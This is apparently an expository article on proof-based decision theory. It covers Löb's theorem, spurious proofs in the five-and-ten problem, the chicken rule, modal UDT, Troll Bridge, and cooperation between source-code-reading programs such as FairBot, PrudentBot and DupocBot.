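A proof-based agent cannot act on a claim that is probable but unproven. Suppose someone offers it a bet that pays $1 unless some remote digit of pi is 7, in which case it loses $1. No short proof settles the digit. A person would treat it as having a 10% chance of being 7 and accept, since the bet is worth 80 cents on average. The agent can prove that declining gives $0 but can prove no value for accepting, so it declines. Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use bets on remote digits of pi as an example of why a theory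 of choice should not assume that agents know every mathematical truth. They develop an alternative in which an agent repeatedly tests hypotheses and follows those that yield the rewards they predict.

In other cases no proof exists at any length. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a problem in which action 2 yields a utility of 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. Almost all mathematicians believe Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 looks better. But an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic cannot prove that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 2. Adding an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent would fix this, but one could then build the same problem around the consistency of the enlarged system.

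If the search finds nothing, the agent needs a default. Slepnev suggested a random action or zero. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent gives up if any action lacks a provable utility. A reader suggested giving such actions a utility of zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal.

Another repair is to look for proofs of lower bounds, "A() = *a* implies U() ≥ *u*". *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* introduces these because a program cannot always tell which of two real numbers is larger. The guarantee still holds, because the agent receives at least the utility it proved. Lower bounds also let the agent prove something useful in more cases. If it knows nothing about P(), it can still prove that taking one box gives at least 0 and taking both gives at least 1,000. But it then takes both boxes,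 even if P() is an excellent predictor, because it chooses by the worst result it cannot rule out. This is often too cautious.

Known chances cause less trouble, because a programmer can write them into U(). Suppose the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. U() can return the average payoff:

```
def U():
    return 0.8 * payoff(A(), A()) + 0.2 * payoff(A(), opposite(A()))
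```

The agent proves that cooperating gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it cooperates. Someone has to specify the 80% in advance. The algorithm cannot represent the agent's doubt about a calculation the agent has not finished, as with the digit of pi.

U() also doesn't specify N, the limit on proof length, which is why Slepnev called it a "magic constant". If N is large enough for the "two" proof in Newcomb's problem but too small for the "one" proof, the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000, as it proved it would. For any N, some worlds are so complicated that the useful proofs are longer than N.

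A large N also requires an infeasible amount of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols, and a full proof for even the Newcomb program would be much longer than 100 symbols. Slepnev accepted that the algorithm was impractical and suggested an agent that checks proofs from other sources, such as books on game theory, instead of searching for its own. That agent would still receive the utility proved for its chosen action, but whoever supplied the proofs could influence its choice by leaving some out.

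### Proof-based and updateless are separate choices

Proof-based UDT combines choosing by the prior with working out consequences by proof, and a designer can have either without the other.

The A() used so far receives no observation and returns a single action, so it has nothing to update on. Benson-Tilsen contrasts this model, which is Slepnev's, with Dai's, in which the agent chooses a whole policy. Nesov suggested that an agent could handle observations by returning a small program that assigns an action to each one. Soares and Fallenstein do much the same in the longer version of their paper, where the algorithm searches for proofs about policies.

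In counterfactual mugging, if U() averages over both results of the coin toss, the agent can prove that a policy of paying gives 45 and a policy of refusing gives 0, so it pays. An updateful proof-based agent would first add "the coin landed heads" to its premises. It could then prove that paying gives −10 and refusing gives 0, so it would refuse. Both agents' proofs are valid, but the updateful agent's proofs cover only the case where the coin landed heads.

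Soares and Fallenstein also apply the policy version to a problem they call retro blackmail, which is like counterfactual blackmail except that the researcher bases the forecast on the agent's original source code. Updateless CDT pays because it treats the old code's behaviour as beyond its control. The proof-based agent first looks for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, in which it loses nothing. It finds no such proof for paying, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It finds one for refusing, because the program the researcher examines would refuse too, and the researcher would then not release the virus. To reach this result, the agent must take into account the logical connection to its old code as well as choose a policy.

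An agent can also be updateless without using proofs, as in updateless EDT. Benson-Tilsen describes a related version of UDT that assigns probabilities to complete logical theories of the world and conditions on "my algorithm always follows this policy". This version can represent uncertainty that a proof search cannot. However, an agent that knows too much about its own beliefs may work out that it will not follow some policy, and then it has to condition on something with probability zero.

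In *Ambient Decision Theory*, Nesov gives that name to a variant of UDT that replaces mathematical intuition with first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical proofs. "Ambient" refers to the idea that an agent may control its environment from anywhere its output makes a provable difference, not only from the place where it acts.

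## When proofs mislead the agent, and the repairs

Because of Löb's theorem, a proof-based agent can find a spurious proof, one whose conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it. If the agent accepts the first utility it proves for each action, such a proof can make it take the worse of two options.

### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P, but Peano arithmetic itself proves this only for some. Löb's theorem (1955) is that if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. As Levine notes, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so if Peano arithmetic proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

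A small program shows the theorem at work:

```
def L():
    if Peano arithmetic proves "L() = yes":
        return "yes"
    return "no"
```

At first, either answer seems possible. If a proof exists, L() returns "yes", and if none exists, it returns "no". But the code shows that if "L() = yes" is provable, then L() returns "yes", and Peano arithmetic can prove this much about the code. By Löb's theorem it therefore proves "L() = yes", and the program returns "yes". (The same reasoning lets two programs cooperate by searching for proofs about each other, and it limits how far an agent can trust its own proofs.)

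*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains which properties of a logic lead to the theorem. Write □P for "P is provable". The logic needs sentences that refer to their own provability, and three conditions:

- If the system proves P, it also proves □P.
- It proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- It proves that if □P, then □□P.

Now take a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", and suppose the system proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

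1. Assume □S. Since S is equivalent to □S → P, it follows that □(□S → P).
2. The third condition gives □□S, and the second then gives □P.
3. Since □P → P, it follows that P. The system has now proved □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S, and by the first condition it proves □S.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give P.

A designer could avoid the theorem by choosing a logic that lacks one of the conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that meet all three, and describes these logics as unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. But each condition describes an ability we would want such an agent to have. Without the first, for example, the agent might prove a statement but be unable to prove that the statement is provable.

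### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. It should take the $10, but the agent below, a simple case of one that Benson-Tilsen analyses, takes the $5. For each action, it goes through a list of possible utilities and records the first one for which a proof exists.

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == "ten" else 5

def A():
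    five = first u in [5, 0, 10] with a proof of "A() = five implies U() = u"
    ten  = first u in [0, 5, 10] with a proof of "A() = ten implies U() = u"
    return "five" if five > ten else "ten"
```

Peano arithmetic can prove the following about this code:

1. "A() = five implies U() = 5" follows from the code of U(). The number 5 comes first in the list for that action, so the agent records 5.
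2. Suppose "A() = five" is provable.
3. Then "A() does not return ten" is provable too, and so is "A() = ten implies U() = 0", because an implication with a false premise is true.
4. The number 0 comes first in the list for "ten", so the agent records 0 for that action.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns "five".

So Peano arithmetic proves that if "A() = five" is provable, then A() = five. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A() = five", which removes the supposition in step 2. The agent finds the proof that taking $10 gives $0 and takes the $5. The statement about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10.

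*Embedded Agency* (2019) emphasises that the agent cannot correct this error by learning or thinking more. Any further proofs it found would be consistent with what it already believed.

Step 4 depends on the search order. If the list for "ten" began with 10, the agent would record 10 and take the larger bill. Benson-Tilsen notes that the derivation works only if the agent knows its own search in enough detail to prove that a proof of $0, if one exists, comes before a proof of any other value.

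### Valid proofs from a biased source

The list that starts with 0 looks like an obvious design mistake. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), showed that a more sensible-looking agent can fail in the same way. This agent receives a proof from a separate program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it chooses by some other method. Action 1 gives 5 and any other action gives 10.

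Q looks for a proof of just one statement, X: "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it does not, the utility is at most 5." If X is provable, Q finds the proof and passes it on, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its premise is false. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it also proves X, so the agent gets 5.

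Nesov commented that Q differs from an ordinary search only in skipping the natural proofs. Slepnev worried that a designer might build such a searcher by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that another action is better has to follow that calculation, so it is long, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. A program that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation led to a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would make the agent choose correctly, so a test of that case would not reveal the fault.

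A reader tried to design a world that would fool an agent that tries all proofs in order of length. Slepnev objected to the early attempts because the agent might find a different proof first, in which case a proof of X would not make X true. The discussion did not settle whether such a world exists.

### The chicken rule

Nesov's repair is to have the agent defy any proof that it will not take a particular action, so that a sound formal system can never contain such a proof. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can answer whether any given program ever stops, and hence whether a statement has a proof of any length. The agent uses a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, and does the following:

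1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, it finds a utility *u* such that S proves "A() = *a* implies U() = *u*". If some action has no such proof, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest utility.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev and Nesov use two lemmas to show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

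The first lemma is that S proves "A() = one implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = two implies U() = 1,000". Both implications follow from the code of U(), as before.

The second lemma is that S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved "A() = one implies U() = 42". Together with the first lemma, this would mean that if A() returned "one", U() would return both 42 and 1,000,000. S would therefore prove that A() does not return "one". But step 1 would then make A() return "one", so S would have proved something false, which cannot happen if S is sound.

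The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box. For the same reason, it takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. The rule also removes the arbitrary limit on proof length and makes the agent optimal in a clear sense, because if S proves that an action is best, the agent takes it.

The obvious drawback is that no computer can run a halting oracle. The agent also has to remain ignorant of its own choice, because S cannot prove the second lemma. Benson-Tilsen calls this an unappealing way of "crippling one's own self-knowledge" and is unsure whether an agent able to delete the rule would keep it.

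The rule also causes trouble between agents that are nearly identical. Suppose two of them play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). In step 1, the first agent looks for a proof that it will not defect, then for a proof that it will not cooperate. The second looks for them in the opposite order. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the first agent would defect and the second would cooperate.

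This matters even if S is consistent, because S cannot prove that it is. Anything S proves must therefore also hold in the hypothetical case where S is inconsistent. In that case the second agent gets 0 for cooperating, so S cannot prove that cooperating gives it 2, and the second agent never cooperates. The only payoff S could prove for the first agent if it defects is 3. If the first agent had proofs for both moves, it would defect and receive 3, which is impossible because the second agent never cooperates. So the first agent lacks a proof for at least one move and gives up. Two agents with the same search order would both have cooperated.

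It is also unclear how to extend the rule to probabilities. The closest equivalent is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal.

Another suggestion is to add a little randomness, so that no action is ever impossible. Slepnev objects that Newcomb's problem calls the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If one random number affects both calls, the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each call has its own random number, accidentally taking one box is no evidence about the prediction, and the agent reasons much as a CDT agent would.

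Soares and Fallenstein think a probabilistic version needs an account of which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic program returned a different output from its actual one, and how that failure would affect other programs.

### Searching from the top down

The five-and-ten agent went wrong because it tried 0 first. Benson-Tilsen asks which search orders are safe, assuming that the agent has an oracle for proofs and that the true utility of every action is provable. The agent's choice then depends only on the first utility it tries for each action and that action's true utility.

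An order can work in one world and fail in another. Suppose the agent tries 7 first for both bills and prefers the smaller bill if there is a tie. With $5 and $10 bills, it takes the $10. With $8 and $10 bills, it takes the $8:

1. Suppose it is provable that the agent will not take the $10. Then any claim about taking the $10 is provable, and the agent records 7 for it.
2. For the $8 bill, the agent records either 7 or 8. In both cases it takes the $8, because of the tie rule or because 8 is more than 7.
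3. So if it is provable that the agent will not take the $10, it will not take it. By Löb's theorem, this is provable.

The safe method is to start with the highest utility that any action could have. Suppose that utility is 100, which is more than either bill is worth. If the agent could prove it would not take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 gives 100. It would then take some action with a recorded utility of 100 and, if the system is sound, receive 100. Neither bill is worth 100, so no such proof exists and the agent records the true values.

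Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order guaranteed to find the best action when the designer knows the possible actions and utilities but not which action leads to which utility. It has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent will not take an action gives it a reason to take that action. As with the chicken rule, the agent cannot tell what it will choose and needs an oracle. The designer must also either know an upper limit on utility or add a symbol that counts as higher than any number. The theorem covers only simple agents of this kind, in worlds where the payoff depends on the action alone.

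### Modal UDT

Slepnev later restated the design in provability logic, a small formal language that adds the symbol □ to "and", "or" and "not". *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) gives a version of Löb's theorem that a formal system can prove about itself, □(□P → P) → □P. This formula is an axiom of GL, the standard provability logic. A computer can determine whether GL proves a given formula, so it can work out, without an oracle, what the agent will do in any problem that fits in this language.

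The agent, known as modal UDT, starts with the best possible outcome and checks the actions one by one. It takes the first action that provably leads to that outcome. If there is none, it moves to the next-best outcome, and if it can't prove that any action leads to any outcome, it takes a default action. It doesn't need a separate chicken rule. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then take that action, or an earlier one with a similar proof, and if the proof system is sound, it would get the best outcome.

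A problem is provably fair if GL proves that the outcome depends only on the agent's action. For every such problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if a suitable true axiom is added to Peano arithmetic. The simplest proof adds an axiom that lists what each action leads to. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It cannot prove that any action leads to something better, because if it could prove this, it would take that action and get an outcome that no agent can get.

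An axiom that contains the answer is of little use to a designer who does not know the problem in advance. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces it with an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that it remains consistent when the first statement is added as an axiom, and so on for enough steps. The designer still has to decide how many steps are enough. The optimality result also holds for a version of the agent with an explicit chicken rule.

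No single version is optimal on every fair problem, because one can construct an "evil" problem for any procedure D. The problem has two buttons and first computes which one D would press in this same problem. It then pays any agent $5 for pressing that button and $10 for pressing the other. D gets $5, and a program that always presses the other button gets $10. The problem is still fair, because the payment depends only on which button an agent presses. A stronger axiom can help modal UDT win the $10 in the problem built against the weaker version, but the new procedure has its own evil problem.

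Whether this counts against D depends on how we imagine D choosing differently. If D is replaced by another program while the problem still refers to D, the other program does better. But if D's own code had led it to press the other button, the problem's calculation would have output that button instead and D would still have received $5, so on this view D made no mistake.

Modal UDT is therefore computable and avoids spurious proofs in its fair problems, which improves on the oracle model. However, few real environments can be written as formulas of provability logic. The optimality result can also fail if the outcome depends on what someone can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does.

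### Troll Bridge

Another proposed repair uses proof length to separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested ignoring an implication if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that its premise is false. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a related conjecture from a workshop, to which Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample. The post proposed a revised conjecture, which Eisenstat also refuted.

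Eisenstat's work led to a problem that also affects agents with the chicken rule. Demski presents it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying is worth 0. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, a program that always crosses gets 10.

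In a simplified version, the agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic proves "if I cross, I get 10", and otherwise stays. Peano arithmetic can then prove the following:

1. Suppose "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. From its code, the agent crosses only if "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is also provable.
3. The two provable statements contradict each other unless the agent stays, so "the agent stays" is provable.
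4. But once there is a proof that crossing gives 10, the code makes the agent cross. Peano arithmetic can verify this, so "the agent crosses" is provable too.
5. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if "crossing gives −10" is provable, then crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, "crossing gives −10" is provable. The agent stays.

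A proof-based agent cannot prove the bridge safe, because that would require proving its own system consistent. Demski therefore does not object to the agent staying where it is, but it is strange that the agent is certain the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed.

In a probabilistic version, the agent's choice itself looks wrong. This agent assigns probability 1 to anything it can prove. It normally takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays off the bridge if there is a tie, but its chicken rule makes it take any action to which it assigns probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

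An agent that is 99% confident it would cross safely should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10. The agent is then certain of that result, so expected utility would never lead it to cross. If it crosses, it must be because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing gives −10, so the agent stays. It would stay even if an explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001, because it no longer treats the explosion as a risk to weigh against the benefit.

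Experience may not help either. Demski describes an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. It might cross many times and receive 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning would not be affected by this argument, but it might still learn not to cross if its early attempts went badly.

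### Whether refusing to cross is an error

One commenter defended the agent's reasoning. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe, which requires proving that its own logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So if the agent crosses, the bridge must blow up, and the agent should therefore stay. The inference is correct for an agent with this code, and an observer who saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion.

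On the opposing view, a correct inference about the agent can still be a bad basis for its choice. Whether Peano arithmetic is consistent does not depend on whether anyone crosses a bridge, but the agent reasons as if it did. Demski compares this to EDT in the smoking lesion problem, where the agent avoids an action because it would be evidence of an internal fault.

Demski also gives a chess example. A player sees that sacrificing the queen leads to checkmate in four moves, but thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger. The player infers that making the sacrifice would show they are a poor player who would bungle the remaining moves, and so decides against it. A record of playing badly could be a good reason to avoid a difficult plan. But the player's reasoning is circular if their only reason to think the sacrifice is bad is that a poor player would bungle what follows.

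In the purely logical version, staying is a reasonable decision for an agent that may act only on proofs, because it has no permitted way to take the risk. But a designer who is confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent would do better with a program that crosses. This version is also fair, because the payoff depends only on the action and a fixed fact of arithmetic.

The case for calling the refusal to cross an error is stronger in the probabilistic version. The agent could treat crossing as a good gamble, but it refuses because of a belief supported only by that belief's effect on the agent. A defender can reply that the troll is unfair, since it responds to why the agent crosses as well as whether it does. That weakens the example as a test of performance, but it doesn't justify the agent's certainty, because the troll's rule doesn't make an explosion inevitable for an agent that crosses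 as a calculated risk.

The result leaves the designer with a dilemma. As Casper describes it, an agent that accepts proofs that it will take some action is vulnerable to spurious proofs, but an agent willing to defy them is vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski considers spurious proofs a much more common problem, so dropping the chicken rule would be a poor response.

A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposed letting the agent stop thinking when it notices that a line of reasoning could be harmful. But the damaging proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before it had thought enough to judge which lines of reasoning are harmful. Demski prefers to let agents learn from experience what their actions lead to. An agent that had crossed many such bridges safely could then expect to get 10, even if a proof implied −10. Demski accepts the drawback that the agent's expectations about its actions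 no longer have to agree with everything it can prove.

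## Choosing against programs that can read the agent's code

In most of the problems so far, one agent makes a choice, and predictors and copies respond to it in a known way. In this section, the other player is also a program, written by a designer with different goals, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Each designer therefore has to consider both what their own program will do and how the other program will react to its code.

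### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and returns an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses this setting to test language models. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are the same as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

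If the players cannot read each other's code, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If they can, this program makes cooperation an equilibrium too:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    return "cooperate" if opponent_code == my_own_code else "defect"
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one designer submits a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the different program gets at most 1.

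Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that players can reach any payoffs in a program equilibrium if some choice of strategies produces them and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to (described in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

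CliqueBot is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two CliqueBots will both defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. The simplest is FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

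It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact they cooperate, by Löb's theorem. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can reason as follows:

1. By the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true. By the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true.
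2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. The argument doesn't assume the programs are identical, so it also works if their designers used different programming languages or, within limits, different formal systems. Löb's theorem made the five-and-ten agent take the smaller bill, but here it helps because the self-fulfilling statement describes a good outcome.

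A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. A replacement program could get a payoff above 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which FairBot's rule prevents.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

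PrudentBot's second test needs a stronger formal system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in Peano arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires ruling out inconsistency, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

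The table gives the outcome of each match, with the payoff to the program on the left in brackets.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Only CooperateBot cooperates (3) | Both defect (1) | Both defect (1) | Both defect (1) |
| FairBot | Both cooperate (2) | Both defect (1) | Both cooperate (2) | Both cooperate (2) |
| PrudentBot | Only CooperateBot cooperates (3) | Both defect (1) | Both cooperate (2) | Both cooperate (2) |

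PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program, because FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with PrudentBot and it could not otherwise tell them apart. Barasz and colleagues prove that, among programs of this logical type, any program that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot without testing a third program must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) suggests that exploiting harmless opponents could help cooperation in a whole population, though some designers may not want to do it. Programs like PrudentBot might drive out CooperateBots by exploiting them, which would leave DefectBots with fewer victims.

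### Searching for proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, search for proofs of any length, a search no real program can finish. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case.

Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the formal system proves that, for every large enough *k*, p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then the system proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The theorem also holds when the limit on proof length is much smaller than *k*, as long as it grows faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of characters needed to write *k* down.

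Critch and colleagues use this theorem to study two programs with opposite defaults:

```
def DupocBot(opponent):      # Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that opponent cooperates with me:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

def CupodBot(opponent):      # Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that opponent defects against me:
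        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proofs it searches. Such a limit matters even against simple opponents. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because even the shortest proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

For large *k*, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous. If a DupocBot finds a proof that its copy cooperates, it cooperates too, which makes the proof's conclusion true. Such a proof exists by the bounded theorem. In the same way, a CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that its copy defects, and that proof also exists. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would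 do, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

The result does not require certainty about the opponent's action. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. When two such programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 if *q* is 0.9.

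Checking every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so a designer can have the program try the standard proof first, and two such programs could finish almost immediately. The theorem also does not give the threshold for *k*, which is a harder problem for designers. Levine lists as an open problem finding an explicit value for two copies of the bounded FairBot in a specific formal system.

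### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they play each other, but could not prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests they should take opposite actions. However, the symmetry might not be exact, because the proof checker might not treat "cooperate" and "defect" alike.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the conjecture for a formal system they designed to make the symmetry exact. It consists of Peano arithmetic and two extra constants, one for each action. The only axiom about these constants is that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then has four steps:

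1. Swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the two actions throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot.
3. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions against each other.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

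This holds for every *k*. With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. The proof would not carry over directly to a system where, for example, one action had a longer name than the other, because swapping the names would then change the lengths of proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an error by Critch and colleagues, who wrote that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is also provable, because its premise is false, and so DIMCID defects. By the bounded theorem, for large enough *k*, DIMCID defects against every opponent. DIMCID's proof is spurious, like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

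### What the computer has checked

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The code covers the formal system, the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the swapping argument and the matches between 12 programs. AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Lean checks every step, so readers do not have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust an existing library of logic and the ten definitions that determine whether the theorems are about the intended programs.

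The 12 programs make 78 pairs, counting each program against itself. The Lean code settles 69 of these and leaves nine undecided. Four of the nine involve DupocBot, and the other five involve CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

The match between DupocBot and a program called DBot shows the difficulty. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return if it can prove that DBot cooperates, and otherwise defects. The proof must show that DupocBot's own search fails against DefectBot, and it must fit within the same limit *k* as that search.

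Nobody knows whether such proofs fit. Showing that the required proof fits for any one of the nine pairs would also show that the formal system can prove, in about *k* symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about *k* symbols long. Logicians have not settled whether that is possible.

The same question affects a bounded version of PrudentBot, which is not one of the 12 programs. This version still defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with itself is undecided. The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by using a stronger formal system for its second test. With limited searches, a stronger system no longer helps, and only the limit can be increased.

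### How much of the code a program needs to see

Two programs may know something about each other without being able to read all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues tested how this affects cooperation, using eight programs and Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Two of the 36 possible pairs are undecided, and in the main analysis they assume DupocBot's search fails in both.

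When programs can read all of each other's code, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. In simulations where programs that earned more than average became more common, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. If DupocBot's search is assumed to succeed in the undecided pairs, the figure is 95.9%.

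To model partial knowledge, the researchers give each program a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. The program cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is at least α, its level of caution. Transparency runs from 0, where the probabilities reveal nothing about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly. One set of tests makes it hard to distinguish programs that act alike, and another makes it hard to distinguish programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

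| Caution (α) | Programs that act alike are hard to tell apart | Programs with similar code are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. In the first set of tests, with caution at 0.8, both players defect in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it.

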